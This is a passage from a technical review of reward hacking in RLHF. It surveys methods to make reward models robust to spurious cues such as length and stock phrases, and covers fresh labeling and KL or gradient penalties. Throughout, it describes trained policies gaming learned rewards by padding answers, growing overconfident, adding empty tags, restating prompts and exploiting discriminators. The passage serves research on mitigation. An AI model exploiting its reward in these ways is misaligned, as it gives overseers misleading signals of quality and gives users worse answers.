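Answers at least doubled in length in every row. For the smaller chatbot, one benchmark score rose by 19 points and the other fell by 6, so the training cannot have only padded the answers or only improved them. Li and colleagues also trained a version whose reward shrank as an answer got longer relative to its other answers to the same prompt. It scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with 1,377 tokens per answer, practically the same as the first version with 2,374, so the extra length brought no benefit on that benchmark.

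Fein and colleagues count this same Skywork model among those that overcorrect for length. The two findings are compatible because a reward model can penalize one way of lengthening an answer and reward another. Fein and colleagues added words to finished mathematics solutions, while Li and colleagues' chatbots could add anything to their answers to everyday requests, including extra points and examples that a reward model may score as substance. On a broader set of prompts, Fein and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and this model's scores. An edit test on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about what a policy will do on another.

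Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the same reward model to train a small Llama chatbot with and without a penalty on length. Without the penalty, training did not change the chatbot's expressed confidence or its accuracy on factual questions. With the penalty, the answers got shorter as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

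Fein and colleagues had found that the reward model scores plain statements above hedged ones, whether or not they are true. The chatbot apparently made little use of this until length stopped raising its reward, much as deleting length from the two-cue reward model increases the weight on apparent quality. The penalty may also have encouraged confidence directly, because an answer without a caveat uses fewer tokens.

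## Can reward models be trained to ignore spurious features?

A length penalty targets one known cue and does not change the reward model. Some researchers have instead tried to train reward models whose scores do not depend on spurious features, including features that nobody has listed. One approach uses invariance methods from causal machine learning and compares data from different sources. Another constructs training examples in which quality and the unwanted features are no longer correlated.

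### Demonstrators as environments

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM) to inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations instead of comparisons to infer a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is nearly optimal. A developer can then train a new policy on that reward.

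Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all demonstrators pursue the same goal but have their own preferences. For example, if 40 people walk from a door to a window by passing a table on the left, and 10 pass it on the right, a learner that pools the recordings may infer a reward for being on the left. In their causal graph, a feature like the route depends both on who is demonstrating and on whether the movement is expert behavior, so it helps predict the label "expert" without causing it. To address this, they treat each demonstrator, or group of similar demonstrators, as an environment.

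In the simplest version, the probability of a run ξ is proportional to exp(ψ · φ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) stands for learned features of the run and ψ for their weights. IRM's penalty for demonstrator e then reduces to

‖ E_e[φ(ξ)] − E_model[φ(ξ)] ‖²

This is the gap between the average features of that demonstrator's runs and those of runs that the learned reward makes likely. Ordinary training closes the gap only for the pooled data. In the example, it can match the pooled figure of 80% on the left, but no single model can match both 100% for one group and 0% for the other. The penalty can reach zero only for features that have the same average for every demonstrator, such as progress toward the window.

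In their main experiments, Ovinnikov and colleagues used five simulated robots. They learned a reward from ten expert runs per robot, changed the simulator's physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives the true reward of these policies after a change in the robots' body mass, for one of the three learning algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty, a standard technique, keeps the learned reward from changing abruptly and doesn't use information about which expert produced each demonstration.

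| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On three of the five robots, the smoothness penalty alone produced most or all of the improvement, so invariance can't account for all of it. With the other two algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest mean on every robot, though some of the differences were tiny compared with the spread between runs.

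The demonstrators in these experiments were also less diverse than the theory assumes. Ovinnikov and colleagues varied them by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies rather than by giving them different preferences. They tuned the penalty's weight separately for each robot and call this dependence on tuning the method's main limitation. A developer without access to the true reward would have trouble choosing the weight.

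### Equalizing scores between groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought invariance into the training of chatbots, but at the stage of policy optimization. They observed that training quickly raises the reward on easy prompts and neglects hard ones. Their method divides the data into two groups without any labels. A classifier learns to assign responses to groups so that the difference in average reward between the groups is as large as possible, while the policy learns to maximize

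average reward − β · Var(R₁, R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two groups' average rewards. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to responses that probably belong to the better-scoring group, which leaves the policy freer to explore on hard prompts.

Human judges compared the resulting chatbot, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to one trained using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for this stage) and an ordinary KL penalty. The new chatbot won 38.7% of comparisons on harmful prompts and lost 25.8%. On requests for help, it won 28.5% and lost 10.8%. The rest were ties. When Zheng and colleagues removed the group term but kept the adaptive KL penalty, the advantage on harmful prompts nearly vanished, with GPT-4 judging 31.1% of comparisons as wins and 30.1% as losses.

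The method therefore seems to improve policies, but it does not remove spurious features from the reward. R₁ and R₂ are scores from the learned reward model, which the method does not change. Suppose the two groups average 2 and 5 points, and the policy learns to pad its answers, which adds a point to each. The averages become 3 and 6, the variance stays the same, and the objective rises by one point. The variance term would discourage padding only if padding raised scores more in the group that already scored higher. The groups also differ from the environments in invariant prediction, because the classifier sorts responses by score rather than by where they came from.

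A variance penalty has another weakness, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain with its gradient. Each training step on the penalty moves the policy's parameters in the direction

−(R₁ − R₂) · (∇R₁ − ∇R₂)

If R₁ is larger than R₂, penalizing the variance between them raises R₂ but also lowers R₁, so the policy can reduce the variance by getting worse at what it does well. One method treats different wordings of the same request as environments and makes the penalty one-sided. For each request, one version, such as a multiple-choice question, has an answer that a program can check. The score on this "anchor" is a fixed target for the open-ended versions. If the open-ended answers score below the anchor, training reinforces good answers more strongly. If they score above it, training makes them less likely,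 on the assumption that the judge has been too generous.

This raised accuracy on familiar groups of prompts by 12.71% and consistency on unfamiliar ones by 33.49%. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' method, it uses information that doesn't come from a judge that can be gamed, but only for requests that have a checkable version.

### Which environments does preference data contain?

Neither of these chatbot methods trains the reward model itself to be invariant. Training it that way would require dividing the comparisons into environments across which the spurious relation varies but the wanted relation stays the same.

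Datasets from different prompt domains are the easiest candidates for environments, because developers often combine several of them. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, covering areas including everyday help, safety and reasoning. Under the linear threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for IRM, eight environments could expose at most seven spurious features. The relation the reward model should learn probably also varies between datasets. Doing exactly what the user asked usually makes an answer better, but in safety data the better response is often a refusal. An invariance penalty might therefore discard helpfulness along with length, unless the model's features also capture whether a request is dangerous.

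Groups of labelers could serve as environments if they differ in how much they favor long answers but agree on what makes an answer good. Comparing the groups would not reveal a preference for length that they all shared.

The models that wrote the responses are a third possibility. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the relation between an answer's real qualities and its reward would stay the same if another model wrote the answers or another person judged them, while correlations with length or formatting might change. IRM needs both the stable relation and the changing correlations. But the correlations may not change much between chatbots trained on similar data, because these share many habits, and a habit they all share would look invariant.

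Srivastava and colleagues do not look for such variation in existing data. They create it, as do Liu and colleagues.

### Swapping responses between prompts

Liu and colleagues' causal graph contains a prompt X, two responses Y₁ and Y₂, and a label C that records which response the judge preferred. Two hidden quantities lie between the inputs and the label. The contextual signal S measures how much better one response meets the prompt's needs, and depends on X, Y₁ and Y₂. The artifact A depends only on the responses and includes length, bold type and stock phrases. They want a reward model in which S affects C and A does not. They show that we can't always tell from ordinary comparisons whether A affects C, because both responses are always on topic and S and A may be perfectly correlated.

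Their remedy uses responses from other prompts. Each prompt comes with its own winner and loser, and the procedure adds the winners and losers of two other, randomly chosen prompts. This gives 14 new comparisons for each original one:

- In eight of them, one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one, and the label says that the prompt's own response wins.
- In the other six, two borrowed responses meet, and the label is a tie.

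A response borrowed from another prompt is as likely to be long or full of bold type as one written for the prompt, so these artifacts don't help predict the new labels. If the longer response wins 60% of the original comparisons, adding eight new comparisons for each original, all won by the on-topic response, lowers this to about 51%. Liu and colleagues kept only new examples on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or unsure, which left 2.4 million comparisons in total. The method doesn't require anyone to list the artifacts, but it assumes that they are the same whatever the prompt, and that even the losing response to a prompt is better than a response to a different prompt.

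In principle, the method could still leave a reward model that favors length. The original comparisons remain in the data, and longer answers win 60% of them. A flexible reward model could fit all the data by scoring relevance first and then adding points for length only when the answer is on-topic. A trained policy nearly always writes on-topic answers, so it could still gain reward by padding them.

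The method shortened answers considerably. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google chatbot, and used them for best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, they generated one round of five responses per prompt, had the reward model pick the best and worst, and trained the policy to favor the best. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. ODIN is an earlier reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, so its designers had to name length as the spurious feature.

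| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9 | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8 | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5 | 1,723 |

With DPO, ODIN achieved more than three quarters of RRM's improvement by correcting only for length. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM (8.39 and 8.31, against 7.27 for the ordinary model). Most of RRM's benefit may therefore come from correcting for length, which was already a well-known artifact. An experiment with a planted artifact gives some evidence that RRM has a broader effect. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data. Best-of-n sampling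 then chose responses with this phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary reward model.

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

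### Editing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues consider swapping whole responses too coarse because it mainly teaches a reward model to recognize relevance. In the causal graph for their method, Crome, an answer has a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and clarity, and many spurious ones that nobody can list in full. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

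Crome builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The procedure attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
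4. It keeps the new examples that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

With r for the reward model's score and σ for the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is

L = − Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser) − ½ Σ [ log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁) ]

where the first sum runs over all pairs with a preferred answer and the second over the ties. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if both answers get the same score and 1.55 if the scores differ by 3.

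The ties correct for side effects of the edits. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer often makes it longer, so the edited pair alone would train the reward model to score longer answers higher. The same two answers also appear as a tie under an unrelated question, where clarity about the original topic has no value, and this trains the model to give no credit for the extra length. As with RRM, a flexible model could learn to ignore length only in off-topic answers.

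Srivastava and colleagues also tried edits that change only spurious features. One variant paraphrased an answer, and another rewrote the worse answer to match the better one in content but not in style. They labeled both kinds of pairs as ties. The second variant did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on 23 kinds of transformations that should not affect a ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. The variant with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every variant with ties beat the version without them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that editing style tends to change content by accident, and that paraphrases cover only a small part of the variation in a reward model's inputs.

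For pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Much of Crome's gain came from safety, where it reached 87.1% and RRM reached 74.7%. Crome also beat the alternatives on 21 of the 23 reWordBench transformations, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and reWordBench, hardly less than RRM's 21.5%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a reward model is unstable on a comparison if even one meaning-preserving edit reverses its preference. This standard is closer to how a policy exploits a reward model, since one edit that works is enough.

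Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy. Their hardest test was best-of-n sampling, in which GPT-4 compared the answers chosen by Crome and the ordinary reward model. Crome's choice won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% at n = 4, and it won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at n = 32. They see the consistent gains as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features, which become more common among the top answers as n grows. However, Crome's relative advantage stayed about the same, since it won about twice as often as it lost at both values of n. Its win rate and loss rate both rose because the two reward models picked the same or equally good answers less often at n = 32.

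### A language model as editor

If a language model writes the edits, it may pass on its own biases. For example, a model that associates jargon with expertise will add jargon when asked to make an answer more expert, and label the result as better. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to treat jargon as a causal attribute. Reward models are usually built from language models with similar training, so the reward model may already have the same bias.

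Srivastava and colleagues respond with an experiment in which a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, names the attributes and writes the edits. Crome's accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2% in this setup, compared with 82.5% for RRM, and Crome won on 18 of the 23 reWordBench transformations. They conclude that the method works because of its causal design and not just the editor's knowledge. The result is good evidence that Crome does not need the best available editor. It is weaker evidence about shared biases, because two language models can have the same ones, and Gemma-3 belongs to the same family as the reward model's base.

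The ties offer some protection because they penalize the reward model when the editor's habits raise an answer's score even under an unrelated question. They don't help if the editor is wrong about what makes an answer good. Human judges could address that directly by checking a sample of the edited pairs.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem during training by using only responses already in the dataset, which they present as an advantage over methods that generate new text. But their win rates still depend on a language model's judgments. Zheng and colleagues had people repeat their main comparisons and found that GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human judges. This supports using GPT-4 to judge their chatbots' ordinary answers, but the agreement might not extend to answers from a policy optimized against a similar model.

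### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to measure one desired quality of a response directly, which is how well it reflects what the prompt asked for. In the graph for their method, CARP, the prompt X contains an intention W, and the response Y depends on both W and artifacts Z that are independent of the prompt. CARP strengthens the influence of W on the reward.

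It does so with a decoder that tries to recover the prompt from the response. A pretrained network first describes the response by a small set of active features u. The decoder then predicts a numerical summary x of the prompt, and its error is

s = ‖ L·u + b − x ‖²

where L and b are the decoder's parameters. A low error means that the response reveals what the prompt was about. The decoder trains on four responses to each prompt, three of them from different language models. What the four have in common is mostly the prompt's intention, while their stylistic differences tend to cancel out. Lu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, the decoder's output hardly depends on Z. One of these assumptions is that intention and artifacts contribute to the response's representation by simple addition.

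The source models here play much the same role as environments, and the variety seems to help. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make good responses longer or more flattering, then checked how often the decoder's error was lower for the original. It was lower in 79.3% of cases after training on 20,000 prompts with one response each, 83.3% with 80,000 such prompts, and 87.7% with 20,000 prompts and four responses each. For the same total of 80,000 responses, training on four per prompt therefore worked better than training on one per prompt.

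The reward model then trains on the usual comparisons with an adjusted loss:

L = − Σ log σ( (r_winner − r_loser) + k · (s_winner − s_loser) )

The adjusted sum has to fit the labels as closely as the ordinary score gap would, so the trained reward is roughly the ordinary reward minus k · s, and a response gains points for being closer to the prompt's intention.

With a model of 9 billion parameters, CARP scored 86.8% on RewardBench, while ordinary training scored 83.2% and RRM 85.9%. With 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher than CARP, at 75.5% to 74.5%. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on long and short versions of the same answer. The ordinary reward model favored one version by about three to one, while CARP's choices were almost evenly split. CARP preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted from the question in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.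 The only test on a policy used best-of-8 sampling, where CARP raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%. This was a much smaller gain than RRM's, though from a higher starting point.

The decoder's error distinguished preferred from rejected responses 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the score adds something independent of the labelers' judgments and their biases. It also means that the score alone cannot be used to tell which of two typical answers is better. They acknowledge that it can reward answers that are on topic but false, and can conflict with safety because a refusal looks off-topic. They therefore switch it off for the most extreme cases, but accuracy on safety still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%. A policy trained against CARP might also learn to restate the question, which would make the prompt easy to recover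 without improving the answer.

### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leave the data alone and change the reward model's structure. In their graph, the prompt and response determine both causal factors z_c and non-causal factors z_n, and in an ordinary reward model both affect the score. Their method, CausalRM, computes two separate summaries from the language model's internal representation h and lets only z_c reach the output that predicts the reward. A decoder must be able to rebuild h from the two summaries together, so information that z_c drops has to go into z_n. Finally, an adversary tries to predict the human preference from z_n, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The full objective is

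min over encoder, reward output and decoder, max over adversary: L_pref + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · L_rebuild + λ₃ · KL(z_n) − λ₄ · L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, L_rebuild is the decoder's error, and L_adv is the adversary's error. The KL terms penalize the amount of information in each summary.

CausalRM doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, but it is unclear why its objective should find them. In Wen and colleagues' work on copycat policies, the adversary removed a known nuisance, the previous action. In CausalRM, the adversary removes from z_n whatever predicts the label. If longer answers tend to win, length predicts the label, so the adversary pushes length out of z_n and toward z_c, where it can affect the reward. Only the information penalty on z_c counteracts this, and it discourages weak predictors whether or not they are causes. On this reading, CausalRM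 separates information that helps predict the label from information that doesn't, which ordinary training also does.

CausalRM did better in experiments than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses. When only one of two responses had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time, so using the phrase would help any learner predict preferences in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a version trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower. CausalRM's average scores for correct mathematics solutions also barely changed with length, whereas the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

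On comparisons of solutions like those in the training data, CausalRM was right 70.1% of the time and the ordinary reward model 67.9%. On other mathematics datasets, CausalRM was right 85.6% of the time and the ordinary model 83.0%.

### Testing with a trained policy

Yang and colleagues also ran full policy optimization with PPO. In mathematics, they could check the results against a true reward, because a final answer is either right or wrong. They compared CausalRM with two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM learns representations that contrast good and bad solutions. InfoRM uses an information penalty like CausalRM's but has no separate non-causal summary. The table shows the results, in percent, for problems like those in the training data.

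| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Correct answers by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 66.9 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM was less than two points worse than the ordinary reward model on comparisons, but the policy trained on it was almost 20 points less accurate. During training, the reward InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy, while the reward CausalRM predicted moved with it. GoalRM, which does not separate causal from non-causal factors, came within 1.5 points of CausalRM, so it had much of the same advantage over the ordinary reward model.

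A small gain on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will withstand optimization. The next table gives the hardest test of each method. None of the six methods needs a list of spurious features, but most require something else instead.

| Method | Hardest test | What it relies on instead of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Ovinnikov and colleagues' invariance penalty | Full policy optimization, with known true reward | A record of who gave which demonstration |
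| Zheng and colleagues' group term | Full policy optimization, with human judges | Groups inferred from the learned reward |
| RRM | Best of 64, and one round of DPO | Artifacts that do not depend on the prompt |
| Crome | Best of 32 | A language model that can identify and edit real qualities |
| CARP | Best of 8 | Several responses to each prompt, with different artifacts |
| CausalRM | Full policy optimization, with known answers in mathematics | An information penalty that happens to remove the right features |

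Best-of-n sampling can't show whether a policy would learn to produce a new kind of answer that the improved reward model overrates. One round of DPO is a slightly better test, but the policy never gets scores for answers it writes after training begins.

Tests for individual cues also can't show whether removing one cue has led the policy to exploit another. Yang and colleagues tested for length and one stock phrase, both of which they chose themselves. In mathematics, counting correct answers would reveal most such shifts, whatever the new cue was. In open-ended conversation, their policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.1%, but the judge was Qwen3-Max, which is related to the Qwen model they used for both the policy and the reward model. If the judge overrates the same features as the reward model, a policy that exploits those features would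 win these comparisons too.

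## Do fresh labels or limits on policy drift repair the reward model?

Each of these methods trains a reward model and then keeps it fixed while optimizing a policy against it. If covariate shift is the problem, as Spencer and colleagues argued for driving policies, a developer can instead collect new judgments of the policy's current outputs or keep the policy close to the responses that people have already judged.

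### DAgger with comparisons instead of actions

DAgger has the expert label the states that the policy itself reaches. In the equivalent procedure for reward models, the current policy writes pairs of responses and people choose the better one in each pair. The developer retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons, trains the policy against it, and repeats. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this should help because the first reward model learned from the initial model's responses, which mostly deserve low rewards, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves.

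The analogy with DAgger is weakest in what a label contains. DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while a comparison only ranks two responses and can't reveal a fault they share. Suppose a reward model predicts quality as (C + L)/3, where C is apparent quality and L is length, and a policy pads every answer by 6. When a judge compares two padded answers, the padding cancels, so the difference in length is as informative about the difference in quality as it was before. Retraining on any number of such pairs would therefore leave both weights at 1/3, and padding would still add 2 points to the reward. Only a comparison between a padded answer and an unpadded one would expose the error.

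New labels also go out of date, because the next round of training moves the policy toward whatever errors remain in the reward model. Having few errors on the current policy's answers therefore doesn't guarantee good answers after that round. In imitation learning, by contrast, a cloned driver will drive well if it makes few errors in the states it visits itself, which is the basis of DAgger's bound.

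Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind of loop. They began with a reward model and a policy trained on the original recordings. In each round, they took 10 new runs from the latest policy and labeled every pair of runs that included at least one of them. They added these labels to the data and trained the reward model and policy a little further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy's true reward and success rate were still poor.

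The comparisons paired new runs with old ones, so faults shared by the new runs can't explain this failure. But ten runs of one policy probably resemble each other, so the number of labels overstates how much the reward model could learn. With 324 old recordings, one round would yield 3,285 comparisons from only 10 new runs. The policy was also never retrained from scratch, so it may have been unable to unlearn habits from the first, faulty reward model. Although the test is good evidence against this particular schedule, it is weak evidence against fresh labels in general.

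Fresh labels had already worked for language models. Nisan Stiennon and others (2020) and Yuntao Bai and others (2022) retrained their reward models on judgments of newer policies' outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* cites both and calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow.

### How much repeated labeling gains

Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this gain in 2022 from their experiments with GPT-3 models. The large reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons to train the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The true reward first rose and then fell, following

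best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

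Now suppose the developer retrains the reward model k times on the way to distance d. If α and β stay the same and each round covers a distance of d/k, the final true reward under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The second round adds 0.69 · βd, the third 0.41 · βd and the fourth 0.29 · βd. Gao and colleagues note that retraining does not reduce the losses included in α, such as the regressional effect of selecting on a noisy measure.

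Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labeling over four rounds. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model again acted as the judge. After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had drifted to a KL divergence of about 200, but after four rounds it was still positive at that distance. The gains shrank after the third round, roughly as the formula predicts, and some overoptimization remained under every design they tried.

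Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but that could simply be because there was four times as much data. However, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also led to clearly better policies than the first round's reward model, so fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original model in every round gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues conclude that overoptimized policies are hard to recover, which makes it more plausible that Tien and colleagues' policy was stuck. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so it probably holds only if the developer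 stops each round before the true reward starts to fall.

More frequent updates give the policy less time to exploit any one version of the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter chatbot after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their chatbot matched one trained on 200,000 labels in the usual single round. Earlier methods of this kind had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

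They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and also judged the final chatbots. The tenfold saving therefore shows how quickly their method learns that model's preferences, and human judges may be less consistent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a production system that repeatedly retrains its reward models. The reward models did little better than chance on new batches of comparisons from interactive conversations. Adding a batch to the training data improved their accuracy on that batch. Accuracy on older batches did not fall, but it improved little, which suggests that each batch contained different preference patterns. A reward model in such a system always has to score conversations newer than the ones it was trained on.

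### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty requires no new labels. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers often compute it token by token. The token y_t in a response to prompt x costs approximately

β · [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where y_<t is the response so far and β is now the weight of the penalty. A token that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model costs 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy near responses like those that people judged, where the reward model is more accurate.

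A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but not in which direction. In the two-cue example, padding every answer by 1 and selecting better answers both led to a KL divergence of 0.5, but only selection improved quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward itself.

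In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point earned the same true reward with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found something similar with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot against a language model that judged answers without reasoning first. They tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the chatbot hacked its reward to a similar degree with all of them.

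Tien and colleagues tried penalizing drift in their robot tasks, where they had to estimate the KL divergence. They trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the recorded behavior from a policy's, and subtracted its estimate of the divergence from the learned reward. They tried four weights between 0.01 and 10, and none helped. The policies became even worse, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the discriminator as well as the reward model. The discriminator stayed fixed while the policy trained, so its estimates could be wrong for behavior it had never seen. A language model's KL penalty doesn't have this weakness, because both models' probabilities are known exactly. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against using a learned estimate of drift than against limiting drift.

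Other studies show more clearly when a KL penalty helps:

- *The reward model overrates unfamiliar responses.* In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty. It was unnecessary with a reward model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be pessimistic.
- *Training is unstable.* *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, while a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this. The same model still found ways to exploit its reward for longer answers, such as adding empty tags.
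- *The original model is better than what training would produce.* *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies automatic checks that accept some wrong answers along with the right ones. In one setting, training reduced the share of such answers by itself. The penalty pulled this share back to the original model's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another setting, training without this pull ended with an accuracy of zero.

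The last result follows from the formula for the exact KL-regularized optimum, which keeps responses with equal scores in their original proportions. When honest and exploitative answers score equally, the KL penalty therefore preserves the original model's mixture of them, whether or not training would have improved it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose limiting something other than distance. They note that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, since it slows training. Their alternative is to maximize

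E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average learned reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ is the weight of the penalty. They assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards. If the reward model gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score must then be wrong, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error. The penalty steers the policy toward flatter regions. In one experiment, a small model learned school mathematics from a language model acting as judge. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and penalizing it prevented the collapse.

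Ackermann and colleagues do not show that their method avoids reward model errors that have no sharp peaks. A steady bonus for length could be such an error, since adding a few words changes the score only slightly.

They also found that periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model to a more recent version of the policy kept the reward more accurate. Asghari and colleagues similarly penalize distance from a moving average of recent policies. Both methods limit how quickly the policy changes but let it change a lot over time. This approach makes most sense if new labels arrive during training, as they did in Asghari and colleagues' experiments.

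### Which judgments to buy

Expert judgments are often too expensive to collect for every response. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) mentions medical assistance, where a single label may require specialist knowledge and careful thought. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance, so a few hundred expert labels may be more useful for correcting an existing reward model than for training a new one.

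De Haan and colleagues faced a similar choice in imitation learning. They asked the expert only about the states X where their candidate policies disagreed most, as measured by

D(X) = E_G[ KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X)) ]

where π_G is the policy for guess G about which features the expert used, and π_mix is the mixture of all the candidates. The answers had to decide between a limited number of guesses instead of teaching the whole task, so few were necessary. DAgger required hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. As noted earlier, the queries failed on the Atari games.

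Asghari and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They add 100 small networks to their reward model, each of which estimates the reward separately. The chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge sees the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labeling it would have taught the reward model almost nothing. Continuously updating the chatbot and the reward model gave better results than single-round training, and choosing pairs this way improved the results further.

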